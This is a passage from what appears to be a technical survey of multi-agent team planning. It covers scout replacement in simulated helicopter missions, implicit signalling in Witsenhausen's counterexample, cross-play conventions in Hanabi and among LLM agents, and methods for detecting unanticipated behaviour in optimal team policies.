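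STEAM always replaces the last remaining scout when it fails. An optimal policy that makes more replacements than STEAM must therefore sometimes send a transport while another scout is still flying. One that makes fewer almost certainly leaves the last scout unreplaced in some cases, which again strands the transports at the start. The researchers do not spell out these inferences from the two ends of the curve.

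The 2003 experiment did not show STEAM replacing failed teammates too rarely when the cost was low, and the different missions may explain this. In 2002 every helicopter that reached the destination added to the reward, so a transport that became a scout could still contribute by arriving. In 2003 the reward depended on the number of transports. The failure probability also differed, at 0.18 for the U-shaped curve and 0.1 in the later trials that varied the cost.

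The locally optimal policy earned almost as much as the globally optimal one, and the computer found it about ten times faster. Being free to change roles before a failure therefore added little in this mission. It could matter more where a replacement takes a long time to arrive. *Team Formation for Reformation in Multiagent Domains Like RoboCupRescue* (Nair, Tambe and Marsella, 2003) describes such a case in a simulated earthquake. A fire in an empty factory may spread to a hospital, so it could be worth moving fire engines and ambulances closer before it does. The paper uses this example to motivate planning ahead and reports no computed policy. The 2005 journal paper doesn't test replacement decisions either, since it keeps STEAM's replacement rule and optimizes only the helicopters' starting roles.

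The explicit findings come from two small simulated missions, studied by overlapping groups of researchers. In these missions, optimal policies replace failed teammates less as the cost rises, and STEAM replaces the last scout too readily. The transports are instructed to wait, which implies that not replacing the last scout means abandoning the mission.

Role replacement was no surprise, because the designers had given the model an action for it and STEAM already had a rule for it. Giving up was not wholly new either. The 2005 mission program ends the mission once scouting becomes unachievable, even if some transports are intact, and the FC Portugal rule leaves a scout unreplaced if the cost is too high. But neither STEAM's rule nor FC Portugal's leaves a scout unreplaced on the grounds that the new one may crash too, so that choice is the better candidate for an unanticipated behaviour.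 In the simplified example with five steps left, the best policy gives up for this reason, while both rules replace the scout. Even so, the designers had written half of the strategy by hand when they told the transports to wait.

### Dropping tasks on purpose

Later work allows tasks to go undone by design. Agrawal and Varakantham's *Proactive and Reactive Coordination of Non-dedicated Agent Teams Operating in Uncertain Environments* (2017) studies teams whose members may break down or leave for something more urgent, such as traffic police called away to an accident. In one of its methods, each remaining agent calculates what it would gain by taking on some of the departed agent's tasks and dropping some of its own. The agent with the most to gain changes first, and the tasks it drops become available to the others. The process ends when no tasks are left over, when no further change brings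 a gain, or when every agent has changed once, so some tasks may remain undone.

They compare their methods with two simple alternatives. In one, the remaining agents ignore the departure and keep their old policies. In the other, they solve the whole problem again every time an agent leaves, which sets a high standard for comparison but takes too long to use during a mission. Cohen and Mouaddib, in *Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty*, also try to reduce the computation. They rate possible teams with the Elo system, best known from chess, and use the ratings to guide a search in a model derived from the Dec-POMDP.

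Agrawal and Varakantham's agents can drop a task without ending the mission because the team's reward is the sum of the individual agents' rewards. If a patrol misses one street, the team loses only that street's value. In the cargo mission, every delivery depends on an agent scouting a route first, so the decision about one scout determines whether the transports earn anything.

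## Do optimal teams communicate through their actions?

In the helicopter mission, the partner changed speed for its own reasons, and the escort inferred from this what the partner knew. In signalling, by contrast, an agent chooses an otherwise wasteful action so that a teammate will see the result and respond to it. A problem from 1968 with only two decisions shows that optimal teams can signal in this way, and that doing so can greatly improve their performance.

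### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, described two controllers that act one after the other on a single number. One can picture the number as an object's position on a line. The starting position *x*₀ is random, with a normal distribution around 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees *x*₀ exactly and shifts the object by *u*₁. The second sees the new position through noise *v*, which has a standard deviation of 1, and then makes its own shift *u*₂:

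*x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁, where *u*₁ depends on *x*₀

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

*x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂, where *u*₂ depends only on *y*

The team tries to minimise the expected cost

E[ *k*²*u*₁² + *x*₂² ]

The object should therefore end up near 0. The first controller knows where the object is, but moving it adds to the cost. The second can move it without adding to the cost but sees it poorly. This is the same kind of team problem as a Dec-POMDP, with costs in place of rewards and real numbers in place of finite sets. Researchers usually study it at *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5, where the first controller adds 0.04 to the cost by moving the object one unit, and a final miss of one unit adds 1.

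Linear rules, in which each controller multiplies what it sees by a fixed number, are optimal for problems with linear equations, normal noise and squared costs if a single controller with perfect memory makes all the decisions. Many people expected them to be optimal in Witsenhausen's problem too, but they aren't, because his second controller doesn't know what the first one saw.

The best linear cost at the usual settings is 1 − *k*², or 0.96, and two different linear teams achieve it. In one, the first controller multiplies *x*₀ by about 0.96 and leaves nearly all the correction to the second, which then faces a continuous range of possible positions, so noise of size 1 leaves it with an error of nearly that size. In the other, the first controller multiplies *x*₀ by about 0.04, and most of the team's cost comes from moving the object almost all the way to 0.

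In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the object to +5 if *x*₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller knows this rule, so it only has to decide which of two positions the object is in. The positions are ten units apart, so noise of size 1 almost never makes it choose the wrong one. It then subtracts 5 or −5. The cost is about 0.404, of which only 0.00002 comes from the final error.

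Suppose the object starts at 3 and the noise is 0.8. Under the two-position rule, the first controller moves the object to 5 at a cost of 0.16. The second observes 5.8 and moves the object back by 5, to 0. Under the first of the two linear rules, the first controller moves the object to 2.87 at almost no cost. The second observes 3.67 and moves the object back by 3.52, missing 0 by 0.65, for a cost of about 0.42.

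The first controller has moved the object away from where the team wants it, which helps only because it makes the position easy to read. The designer therefore wants to keep the shifts small while still making the position readable, and Witsenhausen quantified this trade-off. If the second controller responds as well as it can, its expected squared error is 1 − *I*, where *I* is the Fisher information of the observation *y*, which measures how sharply the probability density of *y* varies. A density with one broad, smooth hump gives an *I* near 0 (about 0.04 for the linear team that leaves the object nearly in place), and a density with two narrow, separate peaks gives an *I* near 1.

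Neither controller could discover this improvement alone, because the sender and the receiver have to change together to start signalling. Witsenhausen proved that if one controller follows a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear. A team that starts from the best pair of linear rules and improves one controller at a time therefore stays there, although far better policies exist. The pair is locally optimal in Taylor and colleagues' sense.

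### Staircases

Witsenhausen called his own rule far from optimal, and the problem became a standard test for search programs. Bansal and Basar's *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* kept two positions but, judging by the cost, moved them inward to about ±4. Deng and Ho used four positions. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli trained a neural network, and Lee, Lau and Ho searched among staircase-shaped rules. Li, Marden and Shamma's *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games* used a method for learning in repeated games. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) and *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) compared these results with their own.

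| Rule for the first controller | Steps | Cost | Share of the best linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | none | 0.96 | 100% |
| Witsenhausen | 2, flat | 0.404253 | 42% |
| Bansal and Basar | 2, flat | 0.365015 | 38% |
| Deng and Ho | 4, flat | 0.192561 | 20% |
| Baglietto and colleagues | 5, sloped | 0.1701 | 17.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 7, sloped | 0.167313 | 17.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 7, sloped | 0.167079 | 17.4% |
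| Kron and colleagues | 8, sloped | 0.16692462 | 17.4% |
| Mehmetoglu and colleagues | 10, sloped | 0.16692291 | 17.4% |

More steps mean shorter shifts, but they also put the positions closer together, so the second controller mistakes one for another more often. Going from two positions to four cut the cost of shifting from 0.363 to 0.139 and raised the cost of the final error from 0.002 to 0.053. The extra steps in the later rules lie far from 0, where the object rarely starts, so they hardly change the total cost.

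The slopes follow from a short calculation. Suppose the object starts a distance *e* from the middle of its step, and the second controller will subtract the middle value. If the first controller leaves a fraction *s* of that distance uncorrected, the cost is *k*²(1 − *s*)²*e*² + *s*²*e*². This is lowest at *s* = *k*²/(1 + *k*²), or about 0.04. Correcting the last 4 per cent would increase the first term by more than it reduced the second, so each step should rise by about 0.04 for every unit of starting position.

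Lee, Lau and Ho searched only among staircases, so they could not have found anything else. Kron and colleagues assumed nothing about the shape except symmetry around 0 and a fine grid of positions. Their program improved the two controllers in turn, a method that would have made no progress from a linear pair. But it started with a high penalty for shifting the object (*k* = 3), where the first controller does best to leave it alone, and lowered the penalty in stages. Steps appeared by themselves when *k* reached 0.4 to 0.6. The staircase is therefore an unanticipated behaviour of the program, even though people already knew of it. It also passes the reward test easily, since restricting the team to linear rules makes the total penalty nearly six times as high.

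The finer details are less trustworthy. Kron and colleagues' program returned six, seven or eight steps depending on the random samples it used, and the costs differed by less than 0.00003. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) reports that seven steps are best, as Lee and colleagues did. But the number of steps in its solution equals the number of points in its numerical integration, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Mehmetoglu and colleagues present the exact straightness of their steps as a finding, but their program could only fit straight segments.

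Exactly straight steps cannot be optimal. Wu and Verdú proved in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the optimal first rule is strictly increasing, which rules out flat steps. They also proved that a real analytic function recovers *x*₀ from *x*₁. An analytic function that is a straight line on one stretch is the same straight line everywhere, so a rule with one exactly straight step would have to be linear throughout. The optimal steps must bend a little, though the bend may be far too slight to matter for the cost.

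### An optimum that nobody has found

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal policy exists, but nobody has shown that any particular policy is optimal at the usual settings. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) credits a later algorithm with the best-known results, so the last row of the table may not be the record.

Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies*, proved that the cost of the best policy on a grid approaches the optimal cost as the grid gets finer. But a program has to find the best policy on each grid, and searches like Kron and colleagues' guarantee only a local optimum. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) shows that if the object starts at one of *n* whole numbers and the noise is also discrete, then for some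 distributions it is NP-hard even to find a policy whose cost is within a factor of almost *n*² of the optimum. The original problem, which uses normal distributions, may be easier.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have settled when linear rules are optimal. According to their theorem, a linear pair is optimal for every *k* if σ is at most ½. For larger σ, it is optimal exactly when *k* is at least

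(2 − *q*)√(1 − *q*²)

where *q* is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²*q*(2 − *q*)(1 + *q*)² = 1. At σ = 5 the threshold comes to about 1.98, so the usual *k* of 0.2 is deep in the nonlinear region. Below the threshold, the ratio of *x*₁ to *x*₀ under an optimal first rule never settles down, however far out the object starts. No rule with a finite number of straight or smoothly curved pieces of the usual kinds behaves like this. If the theorem is right, every rule in the table falls short of the optimum, perhaps by a minute amount. The result is a new preprint, and Lu and Li say that an AI model helped to expand their arguments into detailed derivations, so it needs independent checking.

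A nonlinear rule can be optimal without being much better than a linear one. Lu and Li ran a direct search on 106 settings below their threshold and found an improvement on the linear rule in only 39. They suggest that the gains in the other settings may come from starting positions so rare that a search misses them. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports a negligible difference between linear and nonlinear rules at *k* = 1 and σ = 1, where Lu and Li's formula gives a threshold of about 1.57. A team there could in theory do better by signalling, but the gain would be too small to notice in practice.

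### Messages without fixed meanings

A planner can also give agents an explicit channel without fixing what the messages mean. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, specified a set of possible messages, a reward penalty for sending one and a delay of one step, but left the sender's policy to determine what each message meant. The receiver lists the beliefs the sender could hold at that time, keeps those in which the sender's policy would send the message received, and updates its own belief accordingly.

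In one test, two robots search a three-by-three grid for a stationary opponent, which they must tag together. Each robot can detect the opponent only from the same cell. If the penalty for sending a message is small, a robot sends one when it finds the opponent, and the other goes straight there. The message doesn't contain a location, but the receiver knows the sender's search route and the time, so it can work out which cell the sender was in. The same symbol therefore refers to different cells at different steps. Spaan and colleagues made this possible by including the time in the state.

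The other test is a meeting problem. Two agents earn 10 if they meet at the right one of two places and lose 10 if they meet at the wrong one. Either can learn which place is right by visiting a "priest", for a penalty of 2. If the penalty for sending a message is 2 or less, one agent visits the priest and tells the other. If it is higher, one agent still visits the priest, while the other goes to one of the places without knowing whether it is right. The informed agent then joins the other only if that place is the right one.

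This silent policy is ingenious but apparently not the best. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty for moving, it earns 10 half the time and loses 2 for one visit to the priest, for an average of 3. If both agents visited the priest, they would always meet in the right place and earn 6. Spaan and colleagues had themselves suggested that this was probably optimal when the penalty for sending messages is too high. Discounting and movement narrow the gap, but they don't close it on a map of seven cells.

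The program probably stopped there because it improved one agent at a time. For example, if the informed agent comes only to the left-hand place, its partner gains nothing from visiting the priest, and as long as the partner always goes left, the informed agent has no reason to go right. To do better, both would have to change at once, as in Witsenhausen's linear pair.

Messages raise the same difficulty. Sending one is pointless until the partner responds to it, and the partner cannot learn to respond until someone sends one. Spaan and colleagues say that their method would not learn to communicate from scratch. They began by having every agent report its latest observation at each step, and let the agents adapt to these reports. The planner then started from this simple code and worked out when a message was worth sending and what else it implied.

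Spaan and colleagues show the gains in graphs, and the scales suggest at most about four points in the meeting problem and half a point in the game of tag. The four-point gain probably overstates the value of messages. By the rough count above, a free message raises the team's earnings to 8, which is 5 more than the silent policy the program found but only 2 more than the better silent policy it missed.

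### Fewer messages than expected

Lesser and Corkill (2014), in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, describe a class of problems for which it was very hard to find instances whose optimal strategy used any communication, even though the agents' tasks affected each other so much that reporting their states seemed bound to help. The observation comes from Hala Mostafa, who had studied Mars rover scenarios for her dissertation. Lesser and Corkill cite it as a private communication from 2011, so readers cannot check how many instances she tried or how heavily messages were penalised.

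Their second example comes from published work by Xuan and Lesser, who in 2002 computed an optimal policy for a team whose members always know each other's states. Separate agents would have to report their states at every step to carry it out. According to Lesser and Corkill, Xuan and Lesser showed that two-agent teams could drop many of these reports without any loss. When each agent guessed its partner's likely state from the partner's policy, the team could drop many more with a small loss.

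Lesser and Corkill add an older case in an extended version of the paper. Several agents, each with a partial view of a situation, had to agree on an interpretation. They usually reached the right one after exchanging only a few high-level hypotheses, because each agent's data had already eliminated most of the alternatives.

Lesser and Corkill hypothesise that if agents have some freedom in how they order their own work, a planner can often find a combination of schedules that leaves them little to communicate. These cases don't show that the agents signalled through their actions. An agent may need no message because its partner's behaviour reveals the answer or because the answer was already predictable, and the number of messages is the same either way. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to hide the partner's behaviour and compute the optimal policy again.

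### When an action can carry a message

An action can work as a signal if the penalty for varying it is small compared with what the partner gains from the information. In Witsenhausen's problem, Kron and colleagues' eight-step rule incurs a penalty of 0.135 for shifts and reduces the second controller's error to 0.032. According to Lu and Li's formula, the nonlinear rules lose their advantage at σ = 5 once *k* reaches 1.98.

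The partner also has to be able to see the difference despite the noise. If σ is at most ½, the starting positions are mostly too close together for that. According to Lu and Li, staircases never help in this case, however small the penalty for a shift.

Finally, both agents must know the policy that gives the action its meaning. The second controller can infer from an observation of 5.8 that the object is at 5 only if it knows that the first controller uses the positions 5 and −5. In Spaan and colleagues' game of tag, the receiver needs to know the sender's search route. A planner that computes both policies together provides this knowledge automatically, but a partner whose policy was computed separately may not have it.

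The form of the signal also depends on the reward. Bansal and Basar proved that a linear rule is optimal in a family of similar problems if the cost function contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost function contains one because the second controller has to cancel a position that the first has altered. If the second controller only had to estimate where the object started, the first could still pass on information by shifting the object, but it would do so with a linear rule.

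A designer who finds a team signalling in this way might prefer to give it a radio. If the first controller could send *x*₀ to the second at no cost, it would leave the object alone, the second would subtract the exact position, and the total cost would fall to zero. The radio would reduce the cost by 0.96 for the best linear team, but by only about 0.17 for a team that already signals through its shifts.

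## Why can an optimal team fail with a new partner?

Two agents can each follow an optimal policy for the same model and still fail when they work together. This happens when the model has several equally good joint policies and the agents follow parts of different ones. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes two chess players who greet each other before a game. They can shake hands or bump fists, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same greeting and −1 if they don't. A team that always shakes hands earns 1, and so does a team that always bumps fists. But if a player from the first team is paired with a player from the second, they earn −1 every time.

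Researchers call a team's score self-play if its members' policies come from the same computation. Cross-play mixes agents from separate computations. For two-agent teams A and B, it is the average over both ways of mixing them:

½ [ *V*(A₁, B₂) + *V*(B₁, A₂) ]

Both greetings work equally well in the model, so the solver's choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on, for example, the random numbers it started from. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 training runs on a tiny signalling game, each with a different random start. Different runs produced different codes, and agents with different codes failed when they played together.

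*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's sense of a convention, a regularity that settles such a choice and sustains itself. The handshake fails the reward test for an unanticipated behaviour, because a team that may not shake hands can bump fists and still earn 1. Relying on some shared arbitrary choice passes the test, because players who had to treat both greetings alike would each choose at random, and the team would average 0. No one can tell from the team's score which greeting it depends on, since the score is 1 either way.

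The escort's inference from its partner's speed is less arbitrary. A transport speeds up to arrive early, so one from another optimal team should speed up for the same reason.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Most experiments on this problem use Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a benchmark. The players build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and the maximum score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all of a partner's matching cards. Hints are limited, so a team benefits if each one conveys more than its literal content. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) mentions a code in which "blue" tells the partner to play their leftmost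 card.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 teams with what was then the best learning method for the game. Agents averaged 23.97 points when playing within their own team and 2.52 when paired with agents from other teams. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

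Their remedy, Other-Play, starts from a list of the model's symmetries. A symmetry *φ* is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves every probability and reward unchanged. In Hanabi, any of the 120 permutations of the five colours is one. At the start of each training game, the program draws a permutation for each agent, so the two agents play the same game in different colours. "Blue means play the leftmost card" is then useless, because the partner may see green. The program maximises

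E[ *V*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) ]

where *φ* is a random symmetry.

The effect also appears in a simpler game, where two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger trained the same way picks the same lever only one time in nine, so the average payoff is 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that can't be swapped with another by relabelling.

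In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it. Self-play scores hardly changed.

Shuffling the colours removes only codes that distinguish between colours. It does not remove a code like that of one of Hu and colleagues' agents, which used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's rank to signal that the card is playable. This is also a convention, though more partners might guess it.

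Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play between programs poorly predicted how well people would do with it. *The Convention Gap* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier work.

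### Transformations that preserve the expected return

Other-Play needs someone to list the symmetries, and it misses conventions that no symmetry connects. Muglich and colleagues show the second problem with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The team gains 10 if Bob correctly guesses "cat", gains 11 if he correctly guesses "dog", and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a lamp on for a reward of 0.01 or leave it off. She can also remove a barrier for a penalty of 5, so that Bob sees the animal himself, or end the game for a reward of 1.

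The best teams use the lamp to signal which animal it is, and "on" can mean either one. Both codes earn about 10.5, but two agents with opposite codes always guess wrong. The robust choice is to remove the barrier, which earns 5.5 with any sensible partner. Other-Play cannot find this policy because the game has no symmetries. Exchanging "on" and "off" would change which lamp setting carries the 0.01 payoff, and exchanging the animals would swap their payoffs of 10 and 11.

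Muglich and colleagues therefore ask less of a transformation. It may change individual rewards, provided that it turns every optimal policy into another optimal policy. They call such a transformation an expected return symmetry, and exchanging the two lamp codes is one. To find and use these symmetries in Hanabi, each agent's training program goes through five steps:

1. It trains six self-play teams from different random starts. The agents occasionally choose inferior actions, and choose an action less often the worse it is. If they chose all inferior actions equally often, exchanging "remove the barrier" and "end the game" would not change the score and would wrongly count as a symmetry.
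2. It picks two actions at random and exchanges them in both players' policies. Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions and therefore 190 possible exchanges, of which the program tries 64.
3. It keeps the policies fixed and trains a neural network to relabel the observations so that the altered teams score as highly as possible. If "hint red" and "hint blue" have changed places, for example, the receiver must read red as blue. The original teams were close to optimal, so the transformation with the highest score is also the one that best preserves it.
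4. It keeps the best 11 transformations and repeats the search with 64 new exchanges. This time it also favours transformations that cancel out on a second application and that combine well with the first 11. It again keeps the best 11.
5. It trains new teams with Other-Play, using these transformations in place of the colour permutations.

The transformations found by the search are approximate symmetries. An exact symmetry would leave a team's average score unchanged, but on teams not used in the search, one transformation lowered the average from about 24.0 to 23.3, and three in a row lowered it to 20.9. Using the transformations still raised the cross-play score to 21.64, compared with 4.02 for ordinary self-play and 8.61 for Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations.

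The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a game in which agents share a kitchen. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank, as Muglich and colleagues emphasise, but mainly because the teams became much worse with their own partners.

Even this wider class of symmetries does not relate some incompatible conventions to each other. Suppose two agents choose between two levers twice and happen to match the first time. They can match again by both staying or both switching, and relabelling the levers never turns staying into switching. An agent that stays will fail to match a partner that switches.

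### Where the scores stand

A simpler change to training has since improved on these results in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard learning method that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random, but made the bonus larger than usual. After training, each agent always takes the most probable action under its policy.

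One of their examples suggests why this works. Two agents each choose one of three options. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. With a partner that chooses at random, the first or second option earns 1/3 on average, while the third always earns 1. Agents that train while their partners are still quite random therefore learn the third option, which also works with strangers.

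| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: self-play training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hu and colleagues: Other-Play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Muglich and colleagues: self-play training | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Muglich and colleagues: Other-Play | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Muglich and colleagues: expected return symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues: small bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
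| Forkel and colleagues: large bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The three groups used different programs, so only scores from the same group are strictly comparable. Forkel and colleagues used another network design to get their best two-player cross-play score, 24.46, which beat the previous record of 24.30. With four players, the small bonus scored higher than the large bonus in self-play (24.59 against 24.34) but far lower in cross-play (0.31 against 24.10), so a developer who looked only at self-play would have picked the small bonus.

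Forkel and colleagues prove that when the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. They withdrew a similar claim about ordinary, noisy training after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still believe it.

The method can also fail. In one version of the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier subtracts 8 but would still earn 2 in total. But a partner that acts partly at random often wastes the information, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 instead. In another game, Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

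Most of these cross-play scores come from repeated runs of a single program. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether agreement between such runs also holds between different implementations, which matters if partners come from different developers.

Language models face the same problem even though they were not trained together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models a written description of a cat-and-dog game in which removing the barrier guarantees a score of 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on for "cat", reasoning that this was the usual code, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Newer models were not consistently better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

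Hayler and colleagues then added a principle to every model's instructions that told it to avoid any code an equivalent one could replace. With this principle, the models consistently removed the barrier, but it made them too cautious in games where they should have built up a convention as they played. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence of less severe failures in Hanabi, where teams mixing two models achieved results between those models' self-play scores.

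### Adapting to the partner

All these methods try to make agents compatible before they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent instead works out what its partners are doing and adapts to them. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions of this approach: the agent could not coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares a common objective, though teammates may also have goals of their own. Other-Play addresses a less demanding problem, because it assumes that the partner's designer has agreed to use the same training rule.

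A common approach is to give the agent a set of teammate types, each with its own way of choosing actions. The agent starts with a probability for each type, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches its teammates, and uses them to plan its response. In a repeated greeting game, the agent can tell a hand-shaker from a fist-bumper after one meeting. If both types are equally likely, it scores 0 on average at the first meeting and 1 at every later one.

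This works only if the partner resembles a type in the library and the first mistake isn't too serious. In the helicopter mission, a transport that misread its escort and flew high past a working radar would have no chance to adapt. The approach can also fail if both agents adapt in the same way. After a mismatch, each player would switch to the other's greeting, and their greetings would differ again.

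### Is it a flaw if nobody asked for new partners?

The objective in the greeting model is the highest expected reward for two agents whose policies the solver computes together, and both teams achieve it. The model does not include strangers, so the solver can fairly be defended on the grounds that low cross-play scores measure something it was not set up to optimise. Designers still have to decide whether the model describes the team they will run.

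A real team can change when a robot returns from repair with newly computed software, or when a planner is rerun on a slightly corrected model and produces a different convention. Mirsky and colleagues treat teams with changing membership as a standard variation of ad hoc teamwork, and Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from different firms, which meet on the road every day.

Some replacements cause no trouble. A spare robot with a copy of the old policy follows the old conventions, and so does a transport that takes over a scout's role under the same joint policy. Keeping the old policy may be the simplest remedy when the same organisation supplies every agent, but it doesn't help when the new partner is a person or another firm's robot.

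The published scores give a rough idea of how common strangers must be before robust training is worthwhile. Let *S* and *X* be the self-play and cross-play scores of ordinary training, and *S*′ and *X*′ those of robust training. If robust training lowers self-play and raises cross-play, it is better overall when the share of games with strangers exceeds

(*S* − *S*′) / [(*S* − *S*′) + (*X*′ − *X*)]

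In the ten-lever game, a robust policy does better on average when more than about 11 per cent of games are with new partners. For Muglich and colleagues' Hanabi agents the threshold is under 2 per cent, so robustness is worth having even if new partners are rare. For their Overcooked agents it is about 94 per cent, so a team that met a new partner in half its games would still do better with its private conventions.

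## How are unanticipated behaviours detected?

A team's private convention becomes apparent when an unfamiliar agent joins and the team's score collapses. Most unanticipated behaviours cause no such drop, since they raise the score. They are also hard to find by reading the policy, a long table of histories and actions in which an odd entry looks much like any other. An analyst therefore needs something to compare the policy with. The helicopter studies used the hand-written coordination rule, which records what its designers thought a sensible team would do.

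### Where the rule loses reward

The comparison starts with expected reward. The analyst picks two or three numbers in the model that might matter, such as the penalty for a message or the probability of a crash, and evaluates both policies for many combinations of them. For each combination θ, the value gap is

gap(θ) = *V*_benchmark(θ) − *V*_rule(θ)

Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything that affects every team equally. For example, frequent crashes lower all scores, but they widen the gap only if the rule handles them worse than the benchmark does.

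Where a plot of the gap is flat and near zero, the rule does about as well as the benchmark. A ridge marks settings where the benchmark policy does something better, and the ridge's position can suggest what that is. STEAM's losses in the escort mission peaked where it switched between always telling and never telling, which suggests that its choice was too coarse. In the cargo mission, STEAM came close to the benchmark when the replacement cost was low and lost more when it was high, as expected of a rule that replaces the last scout whatever the cost.

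A gap plot describes one team with one reward, so an analyst needs several to judge a rule in general. Nair and colleagues started with three scouts and three transports and recommended the FC Portugal rule over STEAM where failures are frequent. In a companion paper, *Integrating Belief-Desire-Intention Approaches with POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and Marsella plotted the same kind of gap for four scouts and two transports, and a rule very similar to FC Portugal's did worse than STEAM as failures became more frequent. The companion paper also used a different reward, which counted every helicopter that arrived and not only the transports. Its result fits poorly with the first paper's remark that other starting teams gave similar results.

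Two policies can also behave differently when the gap in value between them is small. The escort that waits and watches its partner added only 0.011 to the average reward, and very different policies can have exactly the same value. Comparing values therefore detects differences that affect reward, which are not necessarily the strange ones.

The same subtraction works on two optimal policies for teams with different information. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) makes this comparison for aircraft and boats that carry patients to hospital. With six steps, the best team scores 3.18 without communication and 3.20 with full communication. With seven steps, the scores are 3.27 and 6.62, and a team that can communicate only in some situations still scores 6.36. Full communication therefore adds 0.02 with six steps and 3.35 with seven,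 so an analyst would look closely at what the communicating agents do differently with seven steps.

### Counting what the agents do

A gap shows where two policies differ in value but not which actions cause the difference. The easiest next step is to count events under both policies, such as messages sent, role changes and steps spent waiting. In the smaller role-replacement mission of 2002, as the penalty for replacement rose, the optimal number of replacements fell while STEAM's stayed level, and that contrast was enough to identify the problem.

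Averages can hide the behaviour. Suppose one escort sends a message in a randomly chosen fifth of its missions, while another sends one only in the fifth of missions where the transport has missed the explosion. Both average 0.2 messages. Splitting the count by what the escort has seen distinguishes them. The first averages 0.2 messages at either transport speed, while the second sends one message if the transport is slow and none if it is fast. When a count changes sharply with an observation that the rule ignores, the policy is probably using that observation.

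An analyst can also split the reward by part of the mission. For a team of two scouts and four transports, Nair and colleagues calculated upper limits on the reward of 84 for scouting, 3,300 for transport and 36 for bringing in the remaining scouts. About 96 per cent of the possible reward comes from transport, so a large loss almost certainly involves how many transports get through or when they do. Nair and colleagues used these limits to discard poor starting teams without fully evaluating each one.

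### Changing one decision at a time

Counts narrow the search to a type of decision, such as replacing scouts. To find which of these decisions is at fault, Nair and colleagues wrote a program that changes only the rule's responses to chosen triggers. Pynadath and Tambe had derived their locally optimal policy by hand, for a single decision about one message.

The procedure works like this:

1. The analyst lists the triggers, for example "a third scout has crashed", and names the agent that would respond to each.
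2. The program starts with one blank policy. It goes through the mission step by step, and at each step through every history of observations the team could have.
3. If a listed trigger has occurred, the program makes two copies of each policy it holds. In one, the named agent responds, and in the other it doesn't.
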